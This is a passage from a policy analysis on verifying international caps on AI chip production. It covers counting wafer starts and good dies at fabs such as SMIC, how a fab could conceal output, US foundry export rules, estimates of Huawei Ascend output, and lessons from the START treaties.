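Scanners are a natural place to count wafers because every wafer has to pass through them, but each one goes through many times. Fabs without EUV machines split a fine pattern over several exposures in two main ways. They can print half of a layer's lines through one mask and the other half through a second. Or they can print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the originals, which leaves two lines for each one printed. Further exposures then cut the lines to length. The number of exposures depends on the method the fab chose for each layer. Teardowns of finished chips reveal much about these choices, but they can't show how often the fab repeated a faulty exposure.

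Suppose a fab's scanners log 1,050,000 exposures a month and its process needs 35 per wafer (both figures are invented). The fab has processed the equivalent of 30,000 wafers. If it tells inspectors that the process needs 42 exposures per wafer, they will calculate 25,000, and the fab will have hidden 5,000 starts without altering the logs.

Inspectors can avoid converting exposures into wafers by counting the wafers that pass under the mask for the first transistor layer. Every wafer of a given product needs that mask once, however many exposures the later layers take. If the log includes each wafer's identity mark, inspectors can also remove repeats. To hide wafers, the fab would need a duplicate of that mask or a scanner that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors could check for either by counting masks and scanners, which is easier than auditing a secret recipe.

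In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest a simpler method, in which inspectors estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Ten scanners that each expose 250 wafers an hour could make 1.8 million exposures in a 30-day month if they never stopped. At 35 exposures per wafer, they could process about 31,000 wafers a month if they ran 60% of the time, or about 46,000 if they ran 90% of the time. If the same machines made older chips that needed ten exposures per wafer, they could process 108,000 wafers even at 60%.

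Such a limit can show that a small fab could not have broken a cap, but it cannot rule out a violation by a fab with spare machines. Wasil and colleagues also point out that inspectors could judge what kind of chip a site can make from whether it has EUV machines. But SMIC has none. It would also not be enough to find ASML's NXT:1980 scanner, which Patel and colleagues consider perfectly capable of 7nm-class work, because that scanner also makes much older chips.

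### Counting the wafers on the premises

Inspectors can check starts without exposure data by counting the wafers in the fab. In a line that runs steadily, that number equals the monthly starts multiplied by the months each wafer spends there. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish them has about 30,000 in progress, in 1,200 carriers of 25. If it actually starts 15,000 a month, it has about 45,000 in 1,800 carriers.

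The fab could explain the extra carriers by claiming that its wafers take four and a half months to make. Inspectors could test the claim by noting the identity marks of some wafers on one visit and looking for them on the next. The fab could also move the extra carriers out before the inspectors arrived, but 600 carriers of unfinished wafers are awkward to transport and need clean storage, and cameras at the exits would record them.

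The calculation is less accurate when starts rise or fall quickly, or when a fab holds half-finished wafers while it waits for orders. Even so, it is probably the best single way to check a cap on wafer starts, because it relies on a physical count and one visit covers about three months of production.

### What counts as a start?

Fabs use many wafers that never become chips. They use some to check whether a machine is shedding dust, some to fill empty slots in a furnace, and some for experiments that take only a few process steps. An agreement can reasonably exempt these wafers. But engineering lots, which fabs use to test process changes, go through the whole production line and can contain good dies. If a cap exempted them, fabs could evade it by labeling production lots as engineering lots.

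A workable rule would count a wafer when a scanner first exposes it through a mask for a product that the cap covers. Wafers used to monitor dust or fill furnaces never reach that point, but engineering lots do, so the rule would also count a few experimental wafers. The agreement could let the fab subtract those if inspectors watched it destroy them.

The same rule settles some other cases:

- A wafer that the fab reworks keeps its identity mark and counts once.
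- If engineers split a lot of 25 into several smaller ones, the count doesn't change, because it is a count of wafers.
- A scrapped wafer still counts. If the fab could replace scrapped wafers for free, it would have a reason to report good ones as scrap. With 5% scrap, this rule costs the fab 500 wafers out of 10,000 a month, which negotiators can allow for when they set the cap.
- A wafer that arrives partly processed from another fab counts on arrival, unless inspectors counted it there. Otherwise an undeclared fab could make the transistors and a declared one could add the wiring.

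Wafers already in progress when the agreement begins need a separate rule. The example fab would have 30,000 of them, which would yield 480,000 good 910B dies at 20% or 960,000 at 40%. If the agreement ignored them, three months of the fab's production would go uncounted, and a government that expected a treaty would fill its production lines before it took effect. Inspectors would need to count these wafers when the agreement begins, and negotiators could deduct them from the first year's allowance.

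Annual limits create a similar problem at each year's end. Suppose a fab is allowed to start 120,000 wafers a year but has the machines to start 40,000 a month. It could use one year's allowance between October and December and the next year's between January and March, starting two years' worth of wafers in six months. Monthly or quarterly limits would prevent this.

### Lines that make both phone and AI chips

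If a cap covered only AI wafers, inspectors would have to check how the fab labeled wafers on lines that also make phone processors. Liang and Li count 15 Chinese chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7nm-class capacity, so inspectors would have to tell apart many products from many designers.

Once a wafer has its first patterned layers, anyone can see whether it holds about 80 large dies or more than 400 small ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine samples partway through production to check that chips have features the agreement requires. The inspectors could check die size at the same time. Wafer carriers must stay sealed outside clean air, so the fab would have to open them in one of its own wafer-handling machines while inspectors watched.

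Inspectors wouldn't need to open many carriers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses a formula for random checks on AI chips that applies equally well to lots of wafers:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of items to examine, p is the desired chance of finding at least one violation, M is the number of items in violation and N is the total. Suppose a fab declares 30,000 phone wafers a month, in 1,200 lots, but 5,000 of them, or 200 lots, really carry AI dies. Inspectors need to open only 13 lots to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 200. If the fab hid 500 wafers, inspectors would have to open about 137 lots. The formula assumes that the fab can't predict which lots will be picked, so inspectors would have to choose the lots themselves, from the whole line.

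Die size alone won't always identify an AI die, because server processors and the switches that connect AI chips can also be large. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has had both made at TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend. If TSMC stopped making them, production could move to SMIC, and inspectors would need to see the circuit layout to tell them from AI dies. A mask can also print an AI die next to several small ones. The simplest rule would count the whole wafer if it has any AI dies.

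### How feasible is fab inspection?

Baker offers the most detailed plan for catching a fab that under-reports its production. Inspectors would put instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supplies, watch for undeclared purchases of materials, and monitor everything that leaves the site. He thinks the instruments on the machines could have at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempted violation. The estimate is his own judgement, and he doesn't report a trial in a fab.

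A counter at the loading port of a lithography scanner seems a reasonable way to check wafer starts, because it detects every wafer carrier and doesn't depend on the fab's software. Monitoring the power supply is less convincing, because much of a fab's electricity keeps the air clean and the temperature steady whether or not wafers are moving. Monitoring the exits helps less with a cap on starts than with a cap on chips, since finished wafers leave about three months after they start.

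Baker's rough cost estimate assumes that inspectors can measure a fab's output without interrupting production, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. A wafer counter wouldn't interrupt production, but opening lots for inspection would take up some machine time.

The published feasibility ratings measure different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates fab inspection and continuous monitoring as highly feasible within a year. This rating means that there is no major technological obstacle, and it assumes political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. The paper expresses low confidence in most of its ratings. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which shares an author with the first paper, rates the readiness of fab inspections as medium because they would take significant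 effort to put into practice.

Neither paper tests a method for counting wafers. *Technical Requirements* gives its top rating to verified shutdowns of fabs, which satellite images and electricity use could confirm. Checking that a fab has shut down is much easier than checking that it has started only 10,000 wafers.

Harack and colleagues treat chip fabrication as a point where governments could check that hardware matches its approved design, but they don't give fab inspections a rating. They warn that inspectors who visit a sensitive site may learn more than they came to check. They think this risk is small in a data centre, where an inspector sees mostly the building and its equipment. It would be much greater in a fab, where the choice and order of machines reveal a lot about the process.

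SMIC has another reason to keep inspectors away from its machines, which is that recording serial numbers might expose the companies that supplied them. Patel and colleagues say that restricted tools can reach China through third countries. But without a list of machines, nobody can rule out a hidden scanner. As a compromise, inspectors could count the scanners and seal a counter onto each one without recording where the machines came from.

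Interviews with staff could help, since many engineers would know if a fab secretly started thousands of wafers. *Mechanisms* includes interviews in fab inspections. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical, because a government with a lot at stake could keep knowledgeable employees away from inspectors or employ only people it trusts.

### Fabs that nobody declares

Inspectors can count wafers only in fabs they know about. To find the others, Baker proposes satellites and other national intelligence, checks on fab suppliers' sales, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. *Technical Requirements* gives detecting new fab construction its top readiness rating, and *Mechanisms* considers it very difficult to build a whole chip supply chain in secret. Both judgements are plausible for a large new site, because an advanced fab is an enormous building full of machines that only a few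 companies make.

China's recent history suggests a different problem, which is that analysts can know that a fab exists, and often know its name, without knowing what it produces or how much. Patel and colleagues describe a network of fabs that they believe Huawei owns and runs, with more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools and a growing number of shell companies. They cite some reports suggesting that these fabs could together make more than SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware names two firms linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, that are building pilot lines and development capacity.

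Hua Hong shows how quickly a chipmaker can move to a more advanced process. In early 2026, Tom's Hardware described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7nm-class chips, while Hua Hong was expanding its 28nm and 22nm capacity. The reports of Hua Hong's 7nm line came later that year. heise thinks the line may use older ASML scanners, which work for both the older processes and 7nm. Satellite images would show the same building before and after such a conversion.

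A converted line in a known factory is therefore a more likely source of undeclared wafers than a secret fab. A cap would be safer if governments had to declare every fab with scanners that can do 7nm-class work, including fabs that say they make only older chips. At these, inspectors could sample a few lots to see what the fab was printing instead of counting every start.

Suppliers' records would help find undeclared scanners, since ASML knows which machines it has sold and to whom. But Patel and colleagues think Chinese companies may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported chipmaking equipment. Suppliers' records will also become less useful as China makes more of its own machines. Chinese lithography is at about the 28nm level, according to heise, so for now a hidden 7nm-class line would probably still need foreign scanners.

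Even a small hidden line wouldn't be negligible. At a 20% yield, 2,000 secret wafer starts a month would produce 384,000 good 910B dies a year. That is enough for 192,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses, or about an eighth of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

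## How could a count of good dies be checked?

An inspector can count wafers by sight, but has to trust a test to count good dies, because a working Ascend 910B die looks the same as a defective one. The company that designed the chip usually writes the test, often with the fab's help, and the two set the pass mark. A fab that wants to exceed its cap could therefore log good dies as rejects and keep them. Inspectors have several ways to catch this or make it pointless, though most of these methods would reveal the fab's yield.

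### What the tester records

At wafer sort, needles on a board called a probe card touch each die. Through them, the tester runs a program that measures voltages, currents and speeds and compares each one with a limit. The tester then assigns the die to a numbered bin. By convention, bin 1 holds dies that passed every test. Other bins may hold dies with one dead core, dies that draw too much power, or dies with a short circuit.

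Manufacturers keep the results in two main forms. The test data file lists each die's position and bin, and often its measured values. Many testers write it in the Standard Test Data Format, which the tester maker Teradyne devised in the 1980s. The wafer map is a much smaller file that holds a grid with one bin code per die. Packaging machines use it to find the dies they should pick up. SEMI's standard for such maps, E142, also allows them to record where each die goes when a machine moves it from the wafer to a tray or a package. Both are ordinary computer files, so whoever holds them can change a pass to a fail.

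A third record is on the chip itself. Many advanced processors contain tiny fuses that a tester can permanently blow, and manufacturers use them to store an identifier, typically the lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Software can read the identifier years later in a finished chip, so an inspector could look up the die on the wafer map and see what grade it received at sort. A maker could write a false identifier, but if it copied one from a declared die, two chips would carry the same identifier.

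Inspectors can also identify the product at wafer sort, which they can't do from a wafer start. A probe card's needles fit the contacts of only one design, so a card for the 910B can't test a phone processor. An inspector can see the size and layout of each die and count the AI dies on a wafer separately from any small dies beside them. Because wafer sort already tests every die, inspectors don't have to open sampled lots, as they would to catch mislabelled wafers under a cap on starts.

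### Who decides that a die has failed?

The fab in the earlier example, which starts 10,000 wafers a month, could hide half of its output by declaring a 20% yield when the true yield is 40%. It would have to record 160,000 good dies a month as rejects.

The crudest way to undercount good dies is to edit the wafer maps after the test. The fab could also press the probe needles too lightly, so that good dies fail, but a sudden rise in contact failures would look odd. The hardest method to detect is to make the test so strict that good dies really do fail it. The test program might require a clock speed 10% higher than the product needs, or one more working core than the product uses. In the earlier worked example, requiring 25 working cores instead of the 24 the product needs would reject about 18 saleable dies per wafer. The records would be accurate, and the fab could store the rejects and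 retest them later with the usual limits.

A designer that pays for the wafers would normally object if the fab threw away good dies, unless the designer was part of the plan. The Chinese government could ask both Huawei and SMIC to cooperate. Sales invoices may not reveal the scheme either, because foundry customers commonly pay by the wafer.

### Retesting, destroying and tracing rejects

Inspectors could check the count by retesting a sample of the rejects. A few would pass even at an honest fab, because a needle sometimes makes poor contact in the first test or a die is right at the limit. Suppose 2% of an honest fab's rejects would pass (an invented figure). At the fab above, which declares 16 good dies per wafer and hides 16 more among 64 supposed rejects, at least a quarter would pass. If inspectors retested 20 rejects and flagged any fab where three or more passed, they would catch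 the cheating fab about 91% of the time and wrongly flag an honest one less than 1% of the time.

Smaller frauds take more work to detect. If the fab hid only one good die per wafer, about 4% of its rejects would pass a retest instead of 2%. Inspectors would need to retest roughly 580 rejects to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence. At five minutes per die, also an invented figure, that would occupy one tester for two days. The fraud would still hide 120,000 good dies a year. The rejects would have to come from unsawn wafers, since single dies are awkward to probe. Each extra touch of the needles also wears the contacts.

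Retesting with the maker's own program catches only edited results, because a program that fails good dies will fail them again. Inspectors could instead require the fab to keep the measured values, then apply a lower pass mark to them. This would reveal a suspicious number of dies just below a limit, unless the program stops at the first failure and leaves the later measurements blank. Inspectors could also keep a digital fingerprint of the test program, so that the fab couldn't tighten it unnoticed during the year. Or the agreement could set its own pass mark, for instance that a die counts if half its cores multiply matrices correctly at a low clock speed. Someone independent would have to write that test, and would need to learn a good deal about how the chip works inside.

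The independent testing that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires for chip sales to China is only a partial precedent for checking a count of good dies, because the laboratory receives finished products that already run ordinary software. Testing bare dies requires a probe card and a test program made for the specific chip design.

The yield of another product made on the same line can also suggest that a fab is reporting good dies as rejects. If 83% of the phone processors on the line are good, the two yield formulas predict that between 40% and 46% of 910B dies will be flawless. A fab that declares 20% would have to explain the difference. The low yield might be legitimate, for example if many flawless dies can't reach the intended clock speed, so this check is better for deciding where to investigate than for proving a violation.

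Inspectors could instead watch the fab destroy every reject, without needing to know which dies are good. The fab would then lose any good die it had logged as bad. The quantities are manageable, since a 910B die at full wafer thickness weighs about 1.2 grams, and the 640,000 rejects that the cheating fab declares each month would weigh about 770 kilograms. Inspectors could also tell how many dies were removed from each wafer. A sawn wafer sits on sticky tape in a metal frame, and a machine lifts off the dies it needs and leaves the rest in place. An inspector who receives a frame with 64 dies on it knows that someone removed 16, whatever the wafer map shows.

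This only works if every frame is accounted for, so inspectors must know how many wafers reached sort. The fab would lose the rejects that its engineers cut open to find out why dies fail, although the agreement could let it keep a few under seal. A maker could no longer put aside dies with dead cores in the hope of selling them later as a cheaper model. It would have to decide at once whether to keep them, and every die it kept would count.

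Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, finds that similar on-site inspections of chip buyers work but take a lot of labour, so she would save them for high-risk cases. Remote video is cheaper, but a company can stage the scene or even generate a synthetic feed. Staging would be a serious problem if video were used to verify that rejects are destroyed, because dummy silicon looks much the same as real dies on a screen. However, AI dies pass through far fewer sort and packaging sites than there are chip buyers, so a permanent team at each site is more realistic than visits to every buyer.

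Inspectors could also check the identifiers of dies in finished chips against the wafer maps. If the fab hid half of its good dies by listing them as rejects and later used them, half of the dies in its chips would be listed as rejects. Reading ten dies would almost certainly find at least one of them. If the fab hid one good die in 32, inspectors would have to read about 73 dies to have a 90% chance of finding one that was hidden. Both figures assume that hidden dies are as likely as the others to be in the chips that inspectors can reach.

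Packaging plants keep receipts for the dies and memory they take in. Good dies from sort, plus the stock at the start of the year, should equal the dies that went into packages, the dies lost on the way and the stock at the end. Memory also limits how many chips a plant can make. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from abroad, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. If a plant's chips needed more stacks than it had recorded receiving, it would have bought memory, and perhaps dies, off the books.

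| Check | What it catches | What it costs | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest sampled rejects with the maker's program | Edited results | Tester time and some wear on the contacts | Results for the sampled dies |
| Retest with an independent program | Edited results and rigged tests | Engineering work for each new product | Much of the chip's internal design |
| Watch the destruction of all rejects | Nothing directly, but a false reject gains the fab nothing | Staff at each site, and fewer samples for fault-finding | The number of rejects, and so the yield |
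| Read identifiers in finished chips | Rejects that someone later used | Access to data centres | Where the maker's chips went |
| Balance packaging receipts | Undeclared dies that reached a plant | Audits of every packaging company | Output and customers |

Witnessed destruction is the best of these, because a rigged test can't defeat it. Reading identifiers is a useful backup and takes little equipment.

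### What the records would give away

Yield is one of a fab's most closely guarded figures. It determines the cost of a good die, so customers could use it to bargain and rivals could use it to set their prices. Fabs don't keep all such data secret, and TSMC has published defect densities for its own processes. But SMIC's yields are also sensitive because they would show how well export controls are working.

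Besides the yield, the detailed files reveal secrets of both the fab and the chip's designer. A ring of dead dies near the wafer's edge, or a streak across it, can point to the machine that caused the damage. Measured speeds show how the fab's transistors perform, and the bins show which parts of the designer's chip fail most often. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts may forbid even the fab to analyse a customer's design file, so a fab might not be free to give inspectors a test program.

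A fab could disclose less by reporting only its monthly total of good dies, which doesn't reveal yield by itself. But anyone who also knows the number of wafers can work out the yield, since 160,000 good dies from 10,000 wafers means 16 of a possible 80 per wafer, or 20%. Every method of catching hidden rejects in the fab involves looking at the rejects, and counting those also reveals the yield. Negotiators could restrict who sees the figures and keep them on the site, as nuclear inspectors do with some plant data, but inspectors who verify a good-die count thoroughly will still learn the yield.

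### The American rule for foundries

No government requires fabs to report how many good dies they make. The closest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. It followed the discovery that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, were Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

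The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a fab or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made on a 16 or 14 nm process or anything more advanced, it must presume that the item is a controlled AI chip for data centres and needs a licence. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The chip's designer is on an approved list, or qualifies as "authorized", and supplies a datasheet showing that the chip's performance is below the controlled level.
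- The fab packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other restricted destinations, and attests to the number of transistors in the package.
- A packaging company on an approved list makes the same attestation.

The attestation must state that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, and the text has no figure for 2028. The original lists had 33 designers, including Nvidia and AMD, and 24 packaging companies. Firms that apply to join the lists must agree to on-site reviews by American officials, so there is some precedent for inspectors visiting packaging plants.

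The company estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying the area of each advanced die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. The Bureau admits that the estimate may be well above the true number. It chose this measure because it had found performance hard to judge from a design file, whereas a fab knows its own process and can confirm the rest with the packager.

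Inspectors at wafer sort could use the same arithmetic to recognise AI dies. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, one 400-square-millimetre die of the Ascend 950 has about 45 billion transistors and Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor has about 16 billion, so a limit of 30 billion easily separates them. The limit would work less well on TSMC's N3P, which has 224 million transistors per square millimetre. A die of only 134 square millimetres would reach it, and that is about the size of a phone processor.

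Negotiators could also take their definition of die area from the rule. The Bureau calculates a chip's "performance density" by dividing its performance by the total area of its logic dies that have non-planar transistors, which fabs use on all advanced processes. That area includes any disabled cores. Under this definition, the Ascend 950's input and output dies would count only if SMIC made them on an advanced line.

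The reports that fabs must file are less useful. Each quarter, a fab lists the products it sold to each authorized designer, with the quantity of each. The reporting requirement doesn't specify whether to count dies, wafers or packages, and it doesn't cover rejects or yield. Dies that a fab has made but not sold don't appear. Sales to approved designers are exempt, which leaves out Nvidia and most of the largest buyers. Chinese designers can't become authorized, so SMIC's work for Huawei could never appear in the reports.

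Enforcement has been uncertain as well. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, points out that the rule relies mainly on fabs to collect information about their own customers, and doubts that the Bureau has the capacity to check it. Avellar describes the Bureau's budget as small and its technology as outdated. In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped a companion measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and Tom's Hardware understood the announcement to cover the foundry rule too. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the government that the announcement left it unclear whether TSMC could again export unpackaged dies without these checks, though he believed that foundries had generally complied.

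The foundry rule was nevertheless still in effect in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026, about eight months longer than before, to apply for approved status. A new rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it requires a licence worldwide when a fab or packager transfers certain advanced chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. It also changes the presumptions for designers in countries that need licences, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote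 Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so the details may change again.

In the Sophgo case, TSMC made millions of Ascend dies in its own fab without realising that they were for Huawei. A fab's staff can recognise a large AI die, but they can't tell from the die who will end up with it.

### How many Ascend chips did Huawei make in 2025?

Without inspections, even the number of finished chips is uncertain. In an August 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture" at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000, and Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000. The last two figures may not be independent, since both depend on estimates of the same stocks of foreign dies and memory.

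Much of the fourfold difference may come from counting different things. The Commerce Department's figure seems to cover chips that China could make by itself, while the higher ones include chips with dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues count 653,000 910Cs with two dies each and about 152,000 910Bs with one, or roughly 1.46 million dies. They count another 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which brings the two-year total to between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. If a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have used between 2.6 and 3.0 million.

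The 2.9 million or more dies that Huawei got from TSMC could therefore have supplied nearly every Ascend chip of both years, and they could easily account for the 600,000-chip gap between the estimates for 2025. Huawei also used some SMIC dies, and outsiders don't know the proportions. But a projection of 200,000 chips with Chinese dies is compatible with total shipments of 800,000.

Patel and colleagues don't resolve the difference this way. They think the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is far too low because SMIC made many more dies than that would require. Those chips would need at most 400,000 dies, or a little over 530,000 with packaging losses, whereas Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make 2.5 million. Counting only SMIC's dies on both sides therefore widens the gap from a factor of four to about five or six.

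| What someone counted for 2025 | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips China could make by itself | At most 200,000 | Commerce Department projection |
| Ascend chips, whoever made the dies | 800,000 to 805,000 | Epoch AI; Patel and colleagues |
| Logic dies inside those chips | About 1.46 million | Calculated from Patel and colleagues |
| Good Ascend dies made at SMIC | About 2.5 million | Forecast by Patel and colleagues |

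Part of this gap could also come from what was counted. If Commerce officials started from finished chips, the memory shortage would have lowered their count while SMIC kept making dies. They may also have assumed a 20% yield for SMIC, though the letter doesn't explain how they reached the figure. A count at wafer sort would measure SMIC's output directly, but it would miss the TSMC dies, which never passed through a Chinese fab.

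### Counting a die bank

When memory is short, inspectors can learn little about the number of finished chips from the number of good dies. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC had enough logic capacity for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese memory alone would be enough for only about 300,000. With a gap that large, a fab that kept its lines full would put millions of good dies into storage.

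Bare dies keep well in dry storage. Huawei obtained its TSMC dies in 2023 and 2024, according to Moolenaar's letter, and Patel and colleagues expected the last of them to be used by the middle of 2026. A country could store hidden rejects for just as long. This weakens the check on identifiers, because inspectors can read them only on dies that have been built into chips. If only one die in five is built into a chip, the country can keep the hidden ones in storage until the agreement ends.

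Inspectors would therefore need to count the die bank. They could take an inventory when the agreement begins, seal the containers, and open a few at random on later visits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty checks on chips need only reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's do, because it is unrealistic to require hardware that a state can't tamper with. A sealed box of dies meets that standard with ordinary equipment. A state could still break the seals, but other governments would soon know.

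An undeclared store of finished dies is a harder problem. Secret wafer starts leave hundreds of extra carriers in the fab, but a million finished 910B dies weigh about 1.2 tonnes and, packed in trays, would fit into one shipping container. Storing them takes no power except to keep them dry. Unless an informant revealed the store, inspectors would probably first learn of it when the dies arrived at a packaging plant.

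## Would a cap that uses both counts work better?

A cap on wafer starts lets output grow as yields improve, while a cap on good die area depends on a yield that the fab can understate. Negotiators could combine the two counts, and each might make up for the other's weakness. No published proposal does this. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest. They would set quotas in chips and keep a ledger of wafer batches, but they don't connect the two. This section therefore compares three illustrative designs, parts of which appear in proposals and in older arms control agreements: a wafer cap with an assumed yield, a ledger of every printed die, and separate ceilings on wafer starts and good die area.

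### Which error hides more dies?

The possible gain from a combined cap depends on which count is less reliable. The fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and prints 80 Ascend 910B dies on each makes 320,000 good dies a month at a 40% yield. If inspectors miss 2% of the wafers, they miss 200 wafers and the 6,400 good dies on them. If they count every wafer but accept the fab's claim that its yield is 35%, they miss 5% of the 800,000 printed dies, or 40,000 good dies, about six times as many.

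The yield error is larger because five points is an eighth of a 40% yield. In general, understating the yield by δ points hides as many good dies as missing a share δ/Y of the wafers, where Y is the true yield. For this fab the share is 12.5%, or 1,250 wafers a month. At a true yield of 20%, the same five-point error would hide as many good dies as missing a quarter of all wafers.

Both error sizes are assumptions, but people can honestly misjudge a yield by about four points. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes the production of a custom chip for a particle detector. The engineers expected more than 90% of the dies to reach the top grade, based on similar chips made on the same process, and ordered wafers accordingly, but only 85.88% did. *Quality Assurance and Quality Control of the 26 m² SiPM production* (2024) reports that light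 sensors for a dark matter experiment did better than the planned 80% yield, which came from pre-production wafers. Neither product needed an advanced process. Missing 2% of wafers also seems a fair guess, since that would mean about 600 hidden wafers, or 24 full carriers, at the fab at any time.

The comparison reverses if inspectors can measure the yield to within 0.8 points, because an error of that size hides only 6,400 dies. Inspectors might achieve this by watching the fab destroy its rejects. The comparison also reverses if someone runs an undeclared line. A hidden line that starts 2,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield makes 64,000 good dies, and both counts miss all of them. At a 20% yield, which is more likely for a small line with little practice, it makes 32,000, somewhat fewer than the five-point error hides.

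Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. This is less reassuring about older lines converted inside known factories. The nuclear record suggests that undeclared production is a greater danger than diversion from declared sites. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared site under the standard inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the same system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated such sites, it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. If chips follow the same pattern, the largest error will come from undeclared production, which combining counts at declared fabs will not fix.

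### A wafer cap with an assumed yield

In this design, negotiators choose a limit in good die area, then convert it to a limit on wafer starts by dividing it by the good die area they assume each wafer yields. Suppose the limit is 106 square metres a month, or 160,000 good 910B dies. With an assumed yield of 40%, one wafer gives 213 square centimetres, so the fab may start 5,000 wafers a month. Inspectors then count only wafers. The parties revise the assumed yield periodically, say once a year.

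Revising the assumed yield slows the growth in output but doesn't stop it. Suppose the fab's true yield is 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. The assumed yield is correct in the first year and equals the previous year's true yield after that. The fab may start 10,000 wafers a month in the first two years and 5,000 in the third. It makes 8.6 million good dies over the three years, compared with 11.5 million under a fixed wafer cap and 5.8 million under a good-area cap.

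The agreement should assume a defect density instead of a yield, because a single yield for all products would reward a switch to smaller dies. If it assumed a 40% yield for every die, a fab that moved to the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre die could start about 4,650 wafers a month. At a density of 0.14 defects per square centimetre, those wafers would give 152 square metres of good die area, 43% over the limit. If the agreement assumed that density and calculated the yield for each die size, the fab could start only about 3,260 wafers a month and would stay within the limit. The choice between the Poisson and clustered yield formulas matters less, since it changes the result for the 950 by about 4%.

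Negotiators also have to choose how cautiously to estimate yield. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) models a similar problem for a chip designer with a fixed budget. It multiplies gross dies by a yield from the clustered formula, treats the outcome as random, and calculates how many working chips the designer can count on at a chosen level of confidence. An agreement could do the reverse and assume a high yield, one that the fab has only, say, a one in ten chance of exceeding.

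The closest precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could count the other's missiles fairly easily, but not the warheads inside them, so the treaty credited each type of missile with a fixed number of warheads: ten for the Soviet SS-18, eight for the American Trident II and three for the Minuteman III. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and to 6,000 "warheads attributed" to them. Article III, in another copy titled *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*, let each side lower the number of warheads credited to existing missile types, but limited the total reduction across all its missiles.

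Two features of START I would work for wafers. It multiplied something easy to count by an agreed number, and it restricted how far either side could revise that number in its own favour. But the number of warheads agreed for each missile type was close to the most it could carry, and adding more would normally have required flight tests that the other side watched. A fab's yield can double without any visible change. A strict equivalent of START I would assume that every die works. With a limit of 160,000 good dies, the fab could then start only 2,000 wafers a month, and at a 20% yield it would make 32,000 good dies. This would end disputes about yield, but a country with poor yields would not accept it.

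New START, the successor treaty signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles. Wasil and colleagues note that it allowed 18 inspections a year to confirm the number on a missile. But the treaty still assumed one warhead per heavy bomber, however many the bomber could carry. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argues that, partly because of this rule, it wasn't clear that the treaty would reduce deployed warheads at all. An assumed yield that is too low would likewise make the official count lower than the real one.

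The change from START I to New START suggests that an agreement could begin with an assumed yield and replace it with an actual count once inspectors have access to wafer sort. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. But warheads were easier to count than good dies would be. New START let the host cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design, and nobody had to test whether they worked.

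New START also shows that a verified count may not last. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the treaty entered into force in 2011 for ten years, and the parties extended it for five more. That extension ended in February 2026.

### Accounting for every printed die

An agreement could instead require the fab to explain what happened to every complete die it printed. The fab would multiply the number of wafers by the gross dies on each, then assign each die to one outcome. The table shows this for a month's production, using the earlier example of a die with 25 cores and a fab that scraps 5% of its wafers.

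| Outcome | Dies | How inspectors would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with every core working | 299,400 | Wafer-sort records and retests of a sample |
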